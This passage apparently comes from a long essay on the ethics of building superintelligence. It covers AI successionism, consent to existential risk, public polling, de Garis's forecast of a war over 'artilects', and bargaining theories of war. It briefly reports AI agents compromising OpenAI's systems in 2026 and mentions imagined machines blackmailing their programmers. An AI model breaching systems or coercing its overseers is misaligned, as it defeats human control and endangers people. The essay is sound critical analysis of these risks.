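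This scenario is logically sound, as the 99.9% figure shows, but there is little evidence that anyone would act on it. Much of that evidence consists of marriages, shared houses and old links to effective altruism, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He does quote the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". But Hendrycks proposes that the government block the influence of utilitarians within AI companies, which would have officials judging employees by their moral philosophy.

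Hendrycks's alternative to utilitarianism is Eigenism, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of those with whom a person is more closely connected. It explains why parents may put their own children first. Critics object that people often feel closer to their own race or nation, so a theory that bases moral weight on closeness needs some way to rule out prejudice. The weighting also doesn't necessarily protect humanity. If an AI's wellbeing counted for a ten-thousandth as much as a human's, the 1,000 units in the example would shrink to 0.1, and the comparison would favor humans. With 100,000 units, it would favor the AIs again. A firm right not to be replaced would protect people better than giving AI wellbeing less weight.

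From 2009 to 2019, the philosopher Émile Torres belonged to the circles now under criticism, as *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) recounts. Torres thinks the word "successionism" lets too many people escape blame. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who want newly created AIs to replace us from people who want to become digital beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Many of the second group reject AI successionism, but Torres thinks the result for ordinary humans would be the same, because posthumans would have no use for people who took up resources.

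The distinction is useful and was missing from the debate over Musk's post. Torres's conclusion is less well supported, because it treats a prediction about what posthumans would do as though it showed what people like Altman and Amodei want. The prediction may also be wrong, since beings with vast resources could leave humans a very small share. But humans have often failed to spare other species even when doing so would have required little sacrifice, so anyone who promises peaceful coexistence should explain what would enforce it.

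### What successionists can reply

Successionists can fairly say that it would be prejudice to deny a conscious mind all moral concern because it runs on silicon. But deserving moral concern would not entitle AIs to replace us, just as a newcomer to a town can have the same rights as its residents without having the right to evict them.

A better reply is that humanity will change anyway. Over a million years, evolution and technology would make our descendants unrecognizable, and Forethought, a research group, points out that human values would drift too. The choice may therefore be among different successors. Forethought also describes a bargain in which present values govern the nearby part of space while distant regions go to whatever is most valuable. Vox accepts that "human" has never been a fixed category, but answers that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable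 to ourselves. Gradual change also gives each generation a say in what the next will be like, whereas a superintelligence launched in 2028 would decide for all of them at once.

Some successionists say that something of us will survive. At the New York symposium, an AI researcher told Vox's reporter that he was at ease with human extinction because AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that such ideas appeal to people in the industry because believing that the end of humanity would be good relieves the strain of building something they fear will cause it. This may well be true of some of them, but it does not show that their belief is false.

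Even a convinced successionist has little reason to hurry. By the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, a year's delay would lose almost nothing, while launching an unconscious or miserable successor could ruin billions of years of machine civilisation. Anyone who shares Moravec's view of machines as humanity's children should want to be sure that they are conscious before humans give way to them.

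## Who may take the risk on everyone's behalf

Most of the arguments so far concern whether launching superintelligence would be good on balance. But even a good gamble may be wrong if the people whose lives are at stake have not agreed to it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the situation to a taxi ride in which the driver offers to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver has at least asked. Häggström complains that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

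The argument has three premises:

1. Launching superintelligence exposes everyone alive to a risk of death.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk on people without their agreement.
3. People have not agreed.

If all three are true, no company or government may launch superintelligence yet, even if doing so would raise everyone's life expectancy.

### A veto or a majority

In medicine, informed consent gives every patient the right to refuse. Häggström does not think this rule can apply to superintelligence, because a single objector could then stop any project that affected everyone. Much of the technology that made the world rich would never have started under such a rule. But he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because some people could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through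 elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, but that it is reasonable to ask for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population".

This compromise makes the argument more practical but also weaker. Two passengers in a taxi cannot agree to jump the bridge on behalf of a third, and people who voted against superintelligence would still face the risk. A majority can make a decision legitimate, as when a parliament sets a speed limit, but it is not obvious that a majority can legitimately accept a risk of killing everyone.

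Getting a majority of humanity to agree would be very hard. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have only about a fifth of the world's population, so they could not supply a majority even if all their citizens agreed. No institution can hold a world vote. About three in ten people are under 18, and someone else would have to answer on behalf of many of them.

### Operating on everyone at once

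Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery looks weaker when consent matters. A heart patient who chooses surgery bears the risk and gets the benefit. A developer who launches superintelligence can't limit the risk to people who consent to it. The launch exposes everyone, including people with less need of the benefit, and the developer stands to become very rich if it succeeds.

Doctors sometimes operate without consent because they cannot ask for it, for example when an unconscious patient would die before waking up. Developers can ask people for consent, and people have time to answer, since the average person has about 40 years left to live.

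Häggström calls it a kind of paternalism to argue that people would agree to a launch if they understood their own interests. The same reasoning would not permit a doctor to operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the refusal will shorten that person's life. Häggström does not oppose all paternalism, but he objects to taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people much longer lives, which is the best choice under Bostrom's models in some extreme cases. He also thinks Bostrom's silence on consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

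### The people who die waiting

Supporters of an early launch can argue that waiting also exposes people to death without their consent. About 170,000 people die every day, and nobody asked them whether they were willing to wait for a safer system. If the lack of consent makes launching wrong, it seems to make waiting wrong too. A principle that forbids both cannot help anyone choose between them, so anyone who objects to launching without consent has to explain why waiting is different.

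The usual explanation is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Most people think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to walk past one who is drowning. How much worse it is strongly affects when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a launch today would carry a 10% risk. If all deaths count equally, waiting a year is worthwhile for people now alive when it reduces the risk by about 0.68 percentage points, as calculated earlier. If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, a reduction of 0.07 points is enough. Someone who thinks it is never permissible to kill some people to save others would wait until the risk was negligible.

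A company that holds back from launching superintelligence fails to save people, but a government that bans everyone from launching it also stops others from saving them. Holding back a lifeguard would normally be terrible, but not if the lifeguard's boat might explode and kill everyone on the beach. A dying patient can reasonably claim the right to try a dangerous drug, but not one that might start a pandemic. People who die during a delay therefore have a weaker complaint than people whom a launch would kill, as long as the delay is making the launch safer. If nobody is using the time for that, those who die during the delay have a much stronger complaint.

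Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attacks the second premise more directly, noting that people put others at risk of death every day, by driving to work or passing on the flu, without asking permission. This shows that the premise cannot cover every risk, but in a launch of superintelligence, a few people would impose a much larger risk on everyone else. A ten-mile drive in the United States has roughly a one in eight million chance of ending in a death. Drivers also impose similar risks on one another and share the benefits of the roads, under rules that elected governments can change.

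Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to need permission. He would not object to a new model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance already means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a lot for a single product, though he is wary of relying on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

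### Who gains from an early launch

People would also have different reasons to agree or refuse. In the timing model, people with few years left should want an earlier launch than people with many. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain. Other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should therefore want an earlier launch than the young and secure.

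Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, although their younger populations narrow the gap. This would give them less reason to wait. His argument assumes that poor people would actually receive the benefits, which some of his readers doubted.

Many moral theories give extra weight to people who are worse off, a view known as prioritarianism. An invented example shows how this shortens the best delay. Suppose half of humanity has 20 years left to live and the other half has 60, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best delay for the worse-off half is 4.3 years, while a delay of 7.7 years gives the highest average lifespan overall. Counting the worse-off half's interests double shortens the best overall delay to 6.4 years, and counting them triple shortens it to 5.8.

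The result depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers several ways in which the length of a life might matter:

| What makes a person better off | Whose interests get extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left to live | The old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
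| Having reached about seventy | The young | Later |

He rejects the idea that people have a weaker claim just because they have lived longer. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 of the same genetic disease, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50, the child does not seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years.

### The full cup

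The last row of the table is the "full cup" view, that years of life beyond about seventy add little. This view is the main consideration against hurrying on behalf of the worse off. It makes success less valuable, because most of the extra centuries count for little, and failure worse for the young, who could lose the ordinary lifespan they would probably have had. It also gives the young priority over the old, who have already had their share.

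Suppose that years after age seventy add nothing, and that a 20-year-old would live, on average, 45 of the 50 years before then. At the death rate Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the average would rise to about 49. If the only alternative is never launching, this person should accept a risk of at most 1 − 45/49, or about 8%, compared with 97% in Bostrom's first model. An 80-year-old would have nothing to gain or lose. But the years before seventy could still get better, and if life after the launch were twice as good, the 20-year-old's threshold would rise to 54%.

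Even if Bostrom is right to reject this view of what is good for a person, a related view about fairness could still hold. Someone might agree that a ninth century of life would be wonderful and still think it unfair to risk a young person's first seventy years to provide it. Bostrom notes that bioethicists have a similar idea, called "fair innings", but the fair share of life it describes would presumably grow if people normally lived to 500.

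His evidence about old age also supports asking people directly. In the study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, the people who would make decisions for them overestimated how willing the patients were to accept a shorter life in exchange for better health.

### What people say they want

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a ban that should not be lifted without "strong public buy-in", but it does not define that phrase or specify which public has to agree. In announcing the statement, the Future of Life Institute accused technology companies of pressing ahead without "broad public consent". Five Nobel laureates were among the signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety, but the signatures do not show what people who did not sign think.

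For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The poll described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Of those surveyed, 64% opposed developing it before it had been shown to be safe and controllable; 30% said it should never be developed, and 34% would allow it once this had been shown. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

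The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so the wording matters. Respondents read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics feared extreme risks, which is fairly balanced. They also read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some of them. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64%, but that 2023 poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. It had no question about whether anyone should build superintelligence.

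The Bryson Gillette poll also asked about ending disease, ageing and death, the promise at the centre of Bostrom's case. Of the respondents, 58% called this a good reason to build superhuman AI and 22% called it a bad one, while 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to build it. Opponents tended to be older than the population as a whole and supporters younger, the reverse of what Bostrom's account of their interests would predict. Households with incomes below $50,000 ranked an immediate pause second among the policies on offer, but richer households did not rank it in their top three.

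The people who supposedly have the most to gain from haste are not asking for it. Bostrom can answer that stated preferences need not match interests. That defends his claim about their interests, but it doesn't help anyone who needs their consent to take the risk.

Newer polls suggest that most Americans still want AI to slow down:

- In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*.
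- An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) for "too fast".
- A Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September found that 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", as Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The population and question differ from those of the 2025 poll, so the lower figure does not show that opposition has fallen.

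Support for stopping altogether depends heavily on the question. In the 2025 poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% chose stopping development of powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. But 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

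These polls strongly support the third premise for the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. They also weaken the complaint that nobody agreed to wait, since most Americans seem willing to wait at least until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe.

AI researchers are more divided, though the best evidence is old. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 of them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A little over a third preferred slower progress than at the time, and a similar share preferred faster, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. The 15.6% who wanted "much faster" progress outnumbered those who wanted "much slower" by three to one. Another 27% were content with the speed of progress in 2023,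 before AI was writing most of the leading companies' code.

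## Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over superintelligence

Hugo de Garis has predicted since 1989 that a few people will insist on building superintelligence despite the risk, and that the majority, who refuse that risk, will try to stop them by force. He expects the resulting war to kill billions of people. He also spent about two decades trying to build early versions of the machines he thinks people will fight over.

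### A builder of artificial brains

De Garis grew up in Sydney, studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and left Australia in his twenties after avoiding conscription for the Vietnam War. He took up AI at 40 as a doctoral student in Brussels, then spent eight years in Japan trying to build the first artificial brain.

He called his method "evolutionary engineering". He generated small networks of artificial nerve cells, tested how well each one did a task, made random changes to the best and repeated the cycle. This produced circuits that worked, but he usually did not know how they worked. In *An artificial brain*, de Garis and Korkin (2001) planned to build a brain of 75 million artificial neurons to control a robot kitten. The project stalled that year when his new employer, a laboratory in Brussels, went bankrupt. He later taught in Utah and, from 2006, in China, where he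 won a 3-million-yuan grant to build another artificial brain. He retired in 2010.

De Garis's forecast is older than most of this work. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), he called for a world conference on whether people or machines should be the dominant species. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written the same year, he named the two sides Cosmists and "Terras" and expected their conflict to become military. His book on the subject came out in 2005. An early draft, *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), describes the war in detail, and his 2008 paper of the same title is a short summary.

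### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

"Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is de Garis's word for a machine trillions of trillions of times as intelligent as a person. Cosmists want to build artilects even though the machines might wipe out humanity, and Terrans want to stop the Cosmists. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their brains.

The Cosmists' first argument is that human concerns look trivial beside what an artilect could explore and understand, since people live for about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars. Cosmists would see building such a being as humanity's destiny and as a kind of religion compatible with science. In the draft, de Garis imagines a visitor who altered the Earth's bacteria three billion years ago so that they could never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals and Beethoven's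 Ninth would never have existed. He thinks this would have been a tragedy, even though larger creatures went on to eat vast numbers of bacteria, and that never building artilects would be a tragedy too. The analogy is weakened by the fact that bacteria still flourish and nobody supposes that they mind being eaten.

His other Cosmist arguments are about whether anyone could stop artilects from being built, not whether artilects would be good. He argues that curiosity is part of human nature, that intelligent machines will become the world's largest industry, and that neither the American nor the Chinese military can risk letting the other get ahead. He was already predicting this rivalry in 2001.

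The Terrans' main fear is that artilects might regard people as people regard mosquitoes. Nobody could rule this out, because machines produced by evolutionary engineering would be too complex to predict, and even testing one might be dangerous. Cosmists would therefore be risking everyone's life for their own dream. Engineers now train neural networks by other methods, but they still cannot reliably predict what a large one will do, so the argument about complexity still applies. De Garis thinks Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than put billions of people at risk.

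Opponents of artilects would have to act before any were built, because afterwards it would be too late. The English writer Samuel Butler made a similar appeal in 1863 in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He suggested that machines were evolving and would one day rule humanity, and he urged people to declare war on them at once. Butler was probably half joking. He also wanted people to destroy machines, whereas de Garis expects people to kill each other.

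Cyborgs respond that if everyone became an artilect, nobody would be left to fight. De Garis calls this naive, because people would change at different speeds and many would refuse to change at all. He calculates that a few cubic centimetres of artificial brain could process so much more information than a natural brain that the human part would hardly matter. Terrans would think a mother who gave her baby such an implant had killed it. They would hate Cyborgs as much as artilects, and would be even more fearful because they could not easily tell a Cyborg from a person.

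De Garis describes himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), he writes that the end of humanity would be a smaller tragedy than never creating artilects. He also says he is raising the alarm so that people can stop artilects if they choose to. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he is horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath", his word for the death of billions. Critics have called him a hypocrite for continuing his research. He answers that intelligent machines will be useful for decades before they become dangerous, so it is too early to stop. He asks himself whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die, but does not settle on an answer.

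### The road to war

In the 2008 version, de Garis predicts roughly this sequence:

1. Robots and other AI products get smarter every year, and people see the gap between themselves and the machines closing.
2. Alarm spreads from researchers to the public.
3. Political parties form for and against artilects.
4. Extremists assassinate the heads of AI companies and sabotage robot factories.
5. Terrans seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs while they still can.
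6. The Cosmists, who have been expecting this, strike back.
7. Billions of people die.

In an earlier version of the forecast, the 1989 essay, de Garis thought a world state was unlikely to exist in time to enforce a ban. In the 2001 draft, a series of accidents leads every country to ban artilects, and a few hundred Cosmists escape to an asteroid, perhaps disguised as miners or a religious order. They work there on artilects and a secret weapon until people on Earth find out. By the time of his interview with Nason (2007), *Hugo de Garis*, he was predicting a world government by mid-century, so the war would be a "global civil war".

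De Garis writes that how the war breaks out does not much matter, since many scenarios lead to the same result. But if he can change the events and keep the ending, his confidence in the ending must come from something other than the scenarios.

### Smarter machines, sooner than he expected

De Garis based his forecast on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He calculated that by about 2020 a device could store one bit of information on a single atom. An object that fits in the hand has about 10²⁴ atoms, and if each could switch 10¹⁵ times a second, the device would process 10³⁹ bits a second, which he rounded up to 10⁴⁰. For the human brain, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 bits a second per connection to get 10¹⁶ bits a second. A hand-held artilect would therefore be 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain.

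Researchers have stored single bits on single atoms in laboratories, but ordinary devices use far more atoms per bit. A one-terabyte memory card, first sold in 2019, stores about 8 × 10¹² bits in roughly 10²² atoms, or about one bit for every billion atoms. Speed also doesn't guarantee intelligence, and de Garis himself noted in 2008 that the best supercomputers were close to his figure for the brain's speed but still far from intelligent.

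AI has advanced faster than de Garis expected. He thought that neuroscientists would first have to work out how the brain functions, using molecule-sized robots, and that "interestingly" intelligent machines would not appear before 2030. Developers built such machines earlier by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, using ordinary chips.

This early success is a problem for his forecast, because the war depends on slow progress. He calls the time between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth the "climbing time". During those years the public has to become alarmed, and the two camps have to form and arm themselves. He thought ten years might be enough for this, but that a war between Cosmists and Terrans was unlikely with less than about five. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a little over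 five years later. If explosive growth starts around then, by his reasoning people will barely have had time to organise a war. A long pause would give them more time to prepare for one, but also more time to reach an agreement.

### From alarm to killing

De Garis was right that the public would become alarmed, but he expected it too soon. He thought intellectuals would be debating artilects vigorously by 2010. According to Danaylov (2012), *Hugo de Garis on AI*, de Garis was advising on a Hollywood film about the subject in 2012 and believed the issue would be mainstream by 2014. It did not become mainstream until the release of ChatGPT.

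Political parties have not yet divided over AI the way he predicted. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that AI was developing too fast. An issue that cuts across party lines is harder to turn into a war between two camps.

In the 2001 draft, public opinion finally turns after a frightening incident, such as household robots poisoning their owners or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers. When AI agents compromised OpenAI's systems in July 2026, the incident led to a short pause at one company, not a general ban. It was much milder than the incidents de Garis imagined, so it does not show how governments would react to a worse one.

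Assassination and sabotage are the most plausible steps in the forecast, because they take only a few people and some attacks have already occurred. But a violent fringe does not usually start a war. Some American opponents of abortion, who believe that it kills millions of innocent people, have bombed clinics and murdered doctors, but nearly all the others have relied on protests, courts and elections.

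The Terran first strike in de Garis's forecast follows familiar strategic reasoning that a side which expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now. But the Terrans must first take over a world government. He expected one to form because a faster internet would spread a common language and culture, and because nearly every country already belonged to a trade bloc. Political trends are hard to extrapolate, though. In the same 2007 interview, he predicted that China would become a democracy within 10 to 15 years, based on how fast other countries were democratising, but it had not done so by 2022.

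If Terrans did control a world government, they would hardly need to massacre anyone. De Garis feared that Cosmists might be able to build artilects in their basements, so the police would have to spy on people at home. But training the most advanced AI today takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and a government can close a data centre without killing the people who work there. Such control would become harder if better algorithms let people train equally capable AI on a few chips.

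It is also unclear who would fight on the Cosmist side. De Garis expects Cosmism to take hold in the American and Chinese defence departments. But each wants intelligent machines to keep up with the other, and neither has an obvious reason to defend its rival's Cosmists. If the two countries went to war over AI, the war would be between great powers rather than between Cosmists and Terrans.

The draft gives conflicting accounts of the asteroid colony. In one chapter, a few hundred colonists develop a weapon better than anything on Earth. In another, de Garis doubts that they could escape, because billions of people on Earth would invent better technology and hunt them down. The colonists might be able to kill billions of people if they had such a weapon, but the Terrans would probably win long before that if Earth had the better technology.

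### Extrapolating to billions

De Garis gets his death toll from a graph of three wars: the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). He extends the curve to the late 21st century to get "billions". He does not give an equation, and the result depends heavily on which curve he uses. The table shows the death toll for a war in 2090 under different curves, assuming that 75 million people died in the Second World War.

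| How the curve is drawn | Deaths in a war in 2090 |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War | 160 million |
| Constant percentage growth between the same two wars | 9 billion |
| The same, but with 5 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars | 1.5 billion |
| Constant percentage growth between the two world wars | 90 billion |

The last figure is about ten times the number of people now alive. The third row matters because many historians put the toll of the Napoleonic Wars at several million, and changing that one number cuts the forecast by about five-sixths.

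Much of the trend comes from de Garis's choice of wars. He leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that probably killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864. With that war on the graph, there is little or no rise between the 1860s and 1918. He also leaves out every war since 1945, none of which has killed a tenth as many people as the Second World War. And he ignores population growth, although the world had more than twice as many people in 1940 as in 1815.

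Even a better graph would not show that a war over artilects is coming. De Garis describes gigadeath as the typical toll of any major war late this century, so the figure would apply equally to a war over Taiwan or water. Large nuclear arsenals already exist, so a war could kill billions whether or not the trend holds. Those arsenals may even be one reason the great powers have avoided fighting each other directly since 1945.

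### Votes at his own talks

De Garis expects the war to be especially bitter because people are so evenly divided. His evidence is the votes he holds at his own talks, where he asks whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that they might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but he reports that the result is usually between 60–40 in favour and 60–40 against.

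People who go to a lecture about godlike machines are not typical of the public, and this audience had just heard a speaker who admits to being a Cosmist at heart. Their answers also had no consequences for them. Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll used different questions but a much better sample, and its results look closer to de Garis's original guess. Only 5% of American adults wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

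De Garis does not expect the even split to last either. In the 2001 draft he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans when they have to choose, because fear is so powerful. Yet he rejects the idea that the Terrans might win quickly, partly because he expects roughly equal numbers of people on each side to see the problem coming.

He also says that most people, like him, are torn. A room of undecided people can split 50–50 just as a room of fanatics can, but undecided people are much less likely to kill for their side.

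### Whether there must be two camps

In an interview with Bayley, *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, de Garis describes a binary decision about whether to build artilects or not. But people can also disagree about when to build them, how powerful to make them, who should control them and how much evidence of safety to demand. Someone who would accept a 1% risk of extinction in 30 years but not a 10% risk now is hardly a Cosmist, but isn't a Terran either, since de Garis's Terrans accept no risk at all. De Garis's own position was also between the two. He wanted research to continue for another 30 or 40 years, after which humanity should be ready to decide.

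De Garis's Cosmists care more about artilects than about people, so his scheme has no clear place for those who want superintelligence because they think it will be good for humanity. Yet most arguments for speed are based on the prospect of longer lives, greater wealth or protection from a rival. Someone who wants AI for those reasons would have good reason to stop if they became convinced that it would kill everyone. Their dispute with the Terrans is mostly about how large the risk is, and evidence could help to settle it. Only people who would welcome machines even if humanity went extinct have no such reason to stop, and they are probably a small minority.

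De Garis does look for peaceful outcomes. The draft lists eight ways in which humanity might avoid catastrophe, and he thinks none of them is likely:

- The Terrans wipe out the Cosmists quickly, at little cost to everyone else.
- The artilects ignore people and leave the planet.
- Cosmism becomes so unpopular that it dies out.
- Everyone becomes a Cyborg.
- The Cosmists escape into deep space and die there.
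- They escape and build artilects, which then leave the solar system.
- They escape and build artilects, which then die out or kill each other.
- They escape and build artilects, which even greater artilects then destroy.

None of these is a negotiated agreement, but his main scenario includes something close to one, because he thinks every country will most likely ban artilects eventually. Some countries, perhaps including Japan, refuse at first because they fear losing a vital industry to competitors that ignore the ban. Economic embargoes and further accidents then lead them to adopt it. After that, governments no longer disagree and only have to catch the Cosmists who have gone into hiding. De Garis has good reason to worry that a ban would be hard to enforce and might require a police state, but neither problem has to lead to a world war.

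De Garis is more convincing about separating the two sides. In the 1989 essay, he suggested sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build artilects and suffer the consequences themselves, but he recognized that the artilects might come back. The programmer Hal Finney compared de Garis's forecast with Hans Moravec's in an online post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997). Moravec thought that machines in space would leave the Earth alone, but he called this stability temporary. Distance may delay the danger from a machine far more capable than people, but it does not remove it.

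### Science fiction or prophecy

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer who popularised the idea of the singularity, published de Garis's 2001 essay on his website but did not share his pessimism. According to de Garis, the two took opposite sides when they discussed artilects on a BBC programme. In IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), J. Storrs Hall, then president of the Foresight Institute, also disagreed with him and argued that AI would create a utopia. But optimism about the machines only partly answers de Garis, because people might still fight over artilects that would have turned out to be harmless if the Terrans believed the danger was real.

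Other researchers were dismissive. The AI researcher Chris Malcolm called such forecasts "entertaining science fiction horror stories", and the roboticist Kevin Warwick compared this one to a nightmare from a film, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of an old encyclopedia article. Neither remark identifies which step of the forecast is wrong. Warwick had himself argued in a 1997 book that machines would probably take over. De Garis rejects the comparison with *The Terminator* because he expects frightened people to fight each other before machines are clever enough to fight them. When Nason raised the charge of science fiction, de Garis called experts without imagination "competent dullards" and pointed to the foresight of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells, but far more writers have got the future wrong than right.

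Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse. His article *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing that reappear in popular books about AI: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in a purified body. De Garis's work has something like all three. He calls human life "puny", imagines artilects exploring the cosmos and describes Cyborgs who remake themselves as gods. He also calls Cosmism a religion. His story is bleaker than most apocalypses because nobody in it can count on being saved.

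Geraci's reading helps to explain why the forecast grips people, but a prediction can take the form of a prophecy and still be true. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he objects more directly that prophetic books have a poor record of bringing about the apocalypse, and that it is a great leap from a program that answers email to a godlike machine. The second point is weaker now that AI proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the poor record is still a good reason to distrust forecasts of the end of the world.

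De Garis has spent his retirement studying advanced mathematics and physics and posting free lectures online. Lifeboat Foundation's *Hugo de Garis* summarises a later interview in which he expected AI to become a central political issue and countries to compete in a dangerous arms race. He advised people who want to stay relevant to merge with the machines, though he had once dismissed merging as a naive way to prevent the war.

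## Why a dispute over superintelligence could end in force

De Garis's Terrans strike first because they expect to be too weak later. Political scientists call this a preventive war. But *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that expecting to grow weaker does not by itself explain why anyone fights. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement it ends in. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching that agreement.

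Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. They can instead fight, which costs each state $20 and gives it an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The range of such splits is $40 wide, equal to the war's total cost. If one side is stronger, the range moves in its favour but does not disappear.

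### Why bargains fail

Fearon considers three reasons why states might still fight: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems.

Each side has private information about its own strength, so they may both expect to win. If both states in the example were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from a war, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. They cannot settle the matter by telling each other what they know, because each has a reason to bluff. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had expected "some blustering" whatever Russia intended. Being honest can also cause a state to lose a military advantage. In 1904 Russia was almost certain it could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how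 it planned to win.

AI makes such mistakes more likely because it is harder to count than missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack could cripple one side without its knowledge, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

Some disputes seem impossible to divide, and Fearon's examples are abortion and which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He finds indivisibility the least convincing explanation for war, since states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia bosses have used them to share out construction contracts. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that two sides could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. If they don't, he argues, it is because the loser might refuse to accept the result. Whether to build superintelligence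 can also look like a yes-or-no question, but people can bargain over the date, the safety tests and who is in control.

Powell describes a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. This is the part of bargaining theory that bears most on superintelligence.

### A promise nobody can believe

Suppose one side would win a war 70% of the time today, but only 10% of the time once its rival has superintelligence. Each side's losses from war equal 20% of the value of the prize. Fighting now is worth 70 − 20 = 50% of the prize to the first side. If it waits, its rival will be able to get 90 − 20 = 70% by fighting and will not settle for less. That leaves the first side at most 30%, so it attacks now.

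The war leaves both sides worse off. The rising side expects only 30 − 20 = 10% from it and would promise its rival 60% forever to avoid it. But once the rising side was strong, keeping that promise would leave it with 40% when it could fight for 70%.

More generally, let p be the declining side's chance of winning now and q its chance later, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. Fighting now gives the declining side p − c₁. Waiting gives it at most q + c₂. It attacks if

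p − q > c₁ + c₂,

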